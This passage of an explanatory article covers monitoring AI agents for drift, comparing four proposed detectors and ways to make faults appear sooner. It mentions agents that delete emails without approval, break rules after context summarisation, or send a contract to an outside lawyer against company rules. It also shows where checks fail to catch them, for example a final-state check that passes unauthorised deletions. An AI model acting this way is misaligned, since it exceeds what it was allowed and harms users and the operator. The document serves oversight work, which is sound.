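| Human interruptions | Within minutes or hours | Somebody disliked what they saw, provided that anyone was watching |
| Reversals of finished work | After days or weeks | Somebody rejected the result, though their plans may have changed |

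A check of the final state can pass an agent that behaved wrongly. If the check tested only whether the promotional emails had gone from the inbox, the unauthorised deletions would count as a success. A rule such as "delete nothing without the user's approval" would catch them, as long as the checking software keeps its own copy of the rule. If an agent should never break a rule, one confirmed breach is enough for an alarm, so the team doesn't have to wait for hundreds of outcomes.

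Detecting a fault from retries and repeated actions does require statistics, but agents produce many more of these than finished tasks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps a day, and a fault raises the share of failed tool calls from 2% to 4% of steps. With one false alarm per 100 days, the Lorden bound on detection delay is about 1,450 steps, or a day and a half. The same formula gave 100 days for a rise in failed tasks from 5% to 7%.

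The advantage is smaller in practice because errors within a task tend to cluster. If the 50 steps of a typical task provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, detection takes about six days. The team then knows only that more tool calls are failing, and the agent may still finish its tasks as well as before.

An agent's running cost can rise while its results improve. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction multiplied the number of calls per run by 1.7 to 3.1, yet GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher with it on one benchmark. In a group of weaker agents that tended to stop too early, compaction raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%. A cost chart alone would not distinguish useful calls from repetitive ones.

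### Four proposed detectors

Researchers have proposed several ways to turn such records into warnings. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that an agent is stuck or has skipped part of its work. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) compares users' messages with examples of good and bad behaviour. Rath combines 12 measures for groups of agents. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) compares an agent's reasoning with approved examples.

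| Detector | Input | Drift in the tests | Evidence that the score predicts worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The agent's actions and reasoning | Natural | Some, but many successful runs also have warning signs |
| Wang | The user's messages | Mostly invented examples | None |
| Rath | Outputs, tool use, cooperation and interventions | Simulated | Only within the simulation |
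| Narayanan and Nagaraj | The agent's written reasoning | Simulated | None from real tasks |

### Programming agents that get stuck

Liu and colleagues' monitor, LivePlan, keeps two records of each run. One is a graph in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order of actions. If the agent opens a file, runs a test and opens the same file again, an arrow leads back to the first point. The other is a string of letters for the phases of the work, such as N for navigating the code, R for reproducing the fault, P for patching it and V for validating the patch. A run recorded as NNRPV went through every phase, while one recorded as NNRP ended with an untested patch.

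The software then uses fixed rules to check for ten warning signs, including skipped phases, loops and more than seven steps in a row in the same phase. It blocks an action that shows a serious sign, such as submitting an untested patch, but lets the agent continue if the sign is milder. In both cases it gives the agent advice, often from a second, stronger model.

The tests used real software faults from two collections, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. LivePlan raised the share of faults that agents fixed by 5 to 15 percentage points. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3 went from 22% to 34%. Part of this gain came from the advice itself, since DeepSeek-V3 reached 29% when the second model simply gave advice every five steps. Across all three agents, the monitor added 2 to 5 points over regular advice.

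The warning signs are only loosely related to failure. In ordinary runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent fixed the fault and 7.6 when it didn't. On SWE-bench Verified, 78% of ordinary runs had at least one warning sign, but agents fixed the fault in 50%. So at least 28% of these runs had a warning sign and still succeeded, which is more than half of the successful runs. Liu and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate.

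The number of steps was an even poorer guide. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both fixed more faults on SWE-bench Pro with LivePlan, but DeepSeek-V3's average rose from 16 steps to 30, partly because it stopped skipping validation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 75 to 47.

LivePlan can react quickly within a run. In one example, an agent got stuck writing test scripts. The monitor raised an alert at step 22, and the agent submitted a correct patch at step 33. Without the monitor, the agent continued until step 55 and failed. In all 244 runs that LivePlan turned from failure to success, the first alert came in the first third of the run. Because these runs all ended in success, they don't show how often an alert comes too late.

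Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the same signs reveal drift across runs, but a team could count them for each version of its agent. With 20 runs a day and one false alarm per 100 days, if the share of runs with an untested patch rose from 10% to 20%, the Lorden bound would be about 170 runs, or nine days. The high rate of warnings in ordinary runs matters less here, because the team would be looking for an increase in that rate.

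### Scoring the user's messages

Wang's detector, Nautilus Compass, is meant to reveal when a programming agent forgets what its user has told it. It converts each message from the user into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the message is to 25 examples of good behaviour and 35 of bad behaviour. The score is

drift score = average similarity to the three closest good examples − average similarity to the three closest bad examples

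If the averages are 0.45 and 0.50, the score is −0.05. This is below the threshold of −0.032, so the software adds a warning to the agent's context. A close match with any single bad example also triggers a warning.

The detector's score doesn't depend on the agent's output, so if a developer replaced the agent with a much worse one and users sent the same messages, every score would stay the same. The detector can detect requests that might lead to bad behaviour, but not whether the agent has got worse.

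The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 100 invented messages. This figure is too optimistic, because Wang had added ten bad examples based on messages the detector had misclassified in the same test. Without those examples, the AUROC was 0.84. Wang reports 0.83 for messages from real sessions in the abstract, but writes in the section on that test that the results are still to follow.

Wang also tested whether warnings changed what agents did. Six models answered 20 risky requests with and without a warning, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.83 to 0.84, which could easily be chance. The score for resisting false claims about earlier agreements, one of four measures, rose from 0.80 to 0.87. That result passed the usual 5% significance test, but with four independent measures, the chance of at least one passing by luck is nearly one in five.

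### An index for groups of agents

Rath's index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable behaviour. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The consistency of the agents' answers counts for 30% of the index, their use of tools for 25%, how well they work together for 25%, and other signs, such as new kinds of error and human intervention, for 20%. The index is calculated over windows of 50 interactions, and three consecutive windows below 0.75 trigger an alarm.

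If the windows don't overlap, the detector takes at least 150 interactions to raise an alarm. The median workflow in Rath's simulation had only 127, so most would end before an alarm was possible. The index is better suited to agents that work together for months than to a single task.

Combining the measures can also hide a serious fault. If cooperation broke down completely and everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall to exactly 0.75, which isn't low enough to trigger an alarm. A team would notice the breakdown sooner if it also set a threshold for each measure.

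The drifting groups in Rath's simulation needed about three times as many human interventions per task. This result is partly circular because the index already includes interventions.

### Setting a threshold for changes in reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj's method for agents in financial firms collects samples of an agent's written reasoning when people have approved its behaviour, with at least 500 samples for the highest-risk agents. It converts the samples into numbers and measures how far later reasoning has moved from them. An agent's reasoning might shift before its decisions do, for example if a lending agent began to refuse the same applicants for different reasons.

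The threshold has to allow for ordinary variation. A common way to set it is to split the approved samples in half and measure the distance between the halves. In the simulation of 17 agents, this method produced warnings for about 90% of the highest-risk agents whose reasoning hadn't changed.

Sample size can cause this. Suppose the team sets its threshold by comparing two halves of 250 samples each, but calculates the live score from 20. An average of 20 samples varies about 3.5 times as much as an average of 250, so the live score will often cross the threshold by chance. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead set the threshold by repeatedly drawing random samples from the approved reasoning, the same way the live test does. With this threshold, the detector flagged every agent with simulated drift and none of the unchanged ones.

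This is good evidence that the usual threshold can be badly wrong, and this applies to other detectors too. It is weak evidence that the method would find faults in real agents, because an agent's reasoning can also change when its tasks change or the provider releases a new model, and different reasoning may lead to equally good decisions.

### Designing work so that faults appear sooner

An operator can often speed up detection more by changing the agent's work than by adding another detector. For example, the operator could divide a six-hour job into six narrower one-hour jobs. Each can begin with the full instructions and may finish before the software needs to summarise anything. The operator also gets six results to check, the first after an hour. This works only if the parts are separate enough for someone to say what each should produce.

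Checkpoints inside a longer task can help in a similar way, but more checks don't always provide more evidence. Suppose a maintenance agent's failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, and the team splits each task into four stages with a check after each. If the fault affects all stages equally, the four results together provide about as much evidence as the final result alone, and detection still takes about 100 days at 20 tasks a day. If the fault affects only one stage, where failures rise from 1% to 3%, a detector for that stage needs about 34 days. That figure accounts for running four detectors that together raise one false alarm per 100 days. Checkpoints also reveal mistakes that the agent corrects before the end, which don't show up in the final result.

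The operator can store important rules separately so that they are never summarized. Chen had the software save each rule and add it back, word for word, after every summary. In the tests of ordinary compaction, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and added an average of about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so they weren't just refusing everything. Wang and colleagues used a second model to pick out users' instructions and add them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Monitoring software can also check each action against a saved list of rules.

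Reversible actions give people more time to find a fault before the harm becomes permanent, and counting how often users reverse them can help reveal the fault. If an agent moves emails to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, the operator can count how many the user restores. Within days, a rise in that number would be evidence that the agent's decisions had got worse. If the agent deleted emails permanently, the operator might not learn of a mistake until the user looked for a missing email.

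Agents sometimes affect people and systems that the operator doesn't measure. In an example from Chen, an agent breaks a company rule by sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The operator's records would show a completed task, but the lawyer might immediately see that something was wrong.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails a week and two of them wrongly go outside the company. If the operator reads a random sample of 50 a week, it will find one of these about every ten weeks. If a third of the people who received them reported it, the operator would get a report about every week and a half. For this to work, each email needs an address for complaints and an identifier that lets staff find the run in the logs. An automatic check of the recipient would be faster still, but it would only catch violations of rules the operator had written down, while outsiders can also report harm that no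 rule covers.
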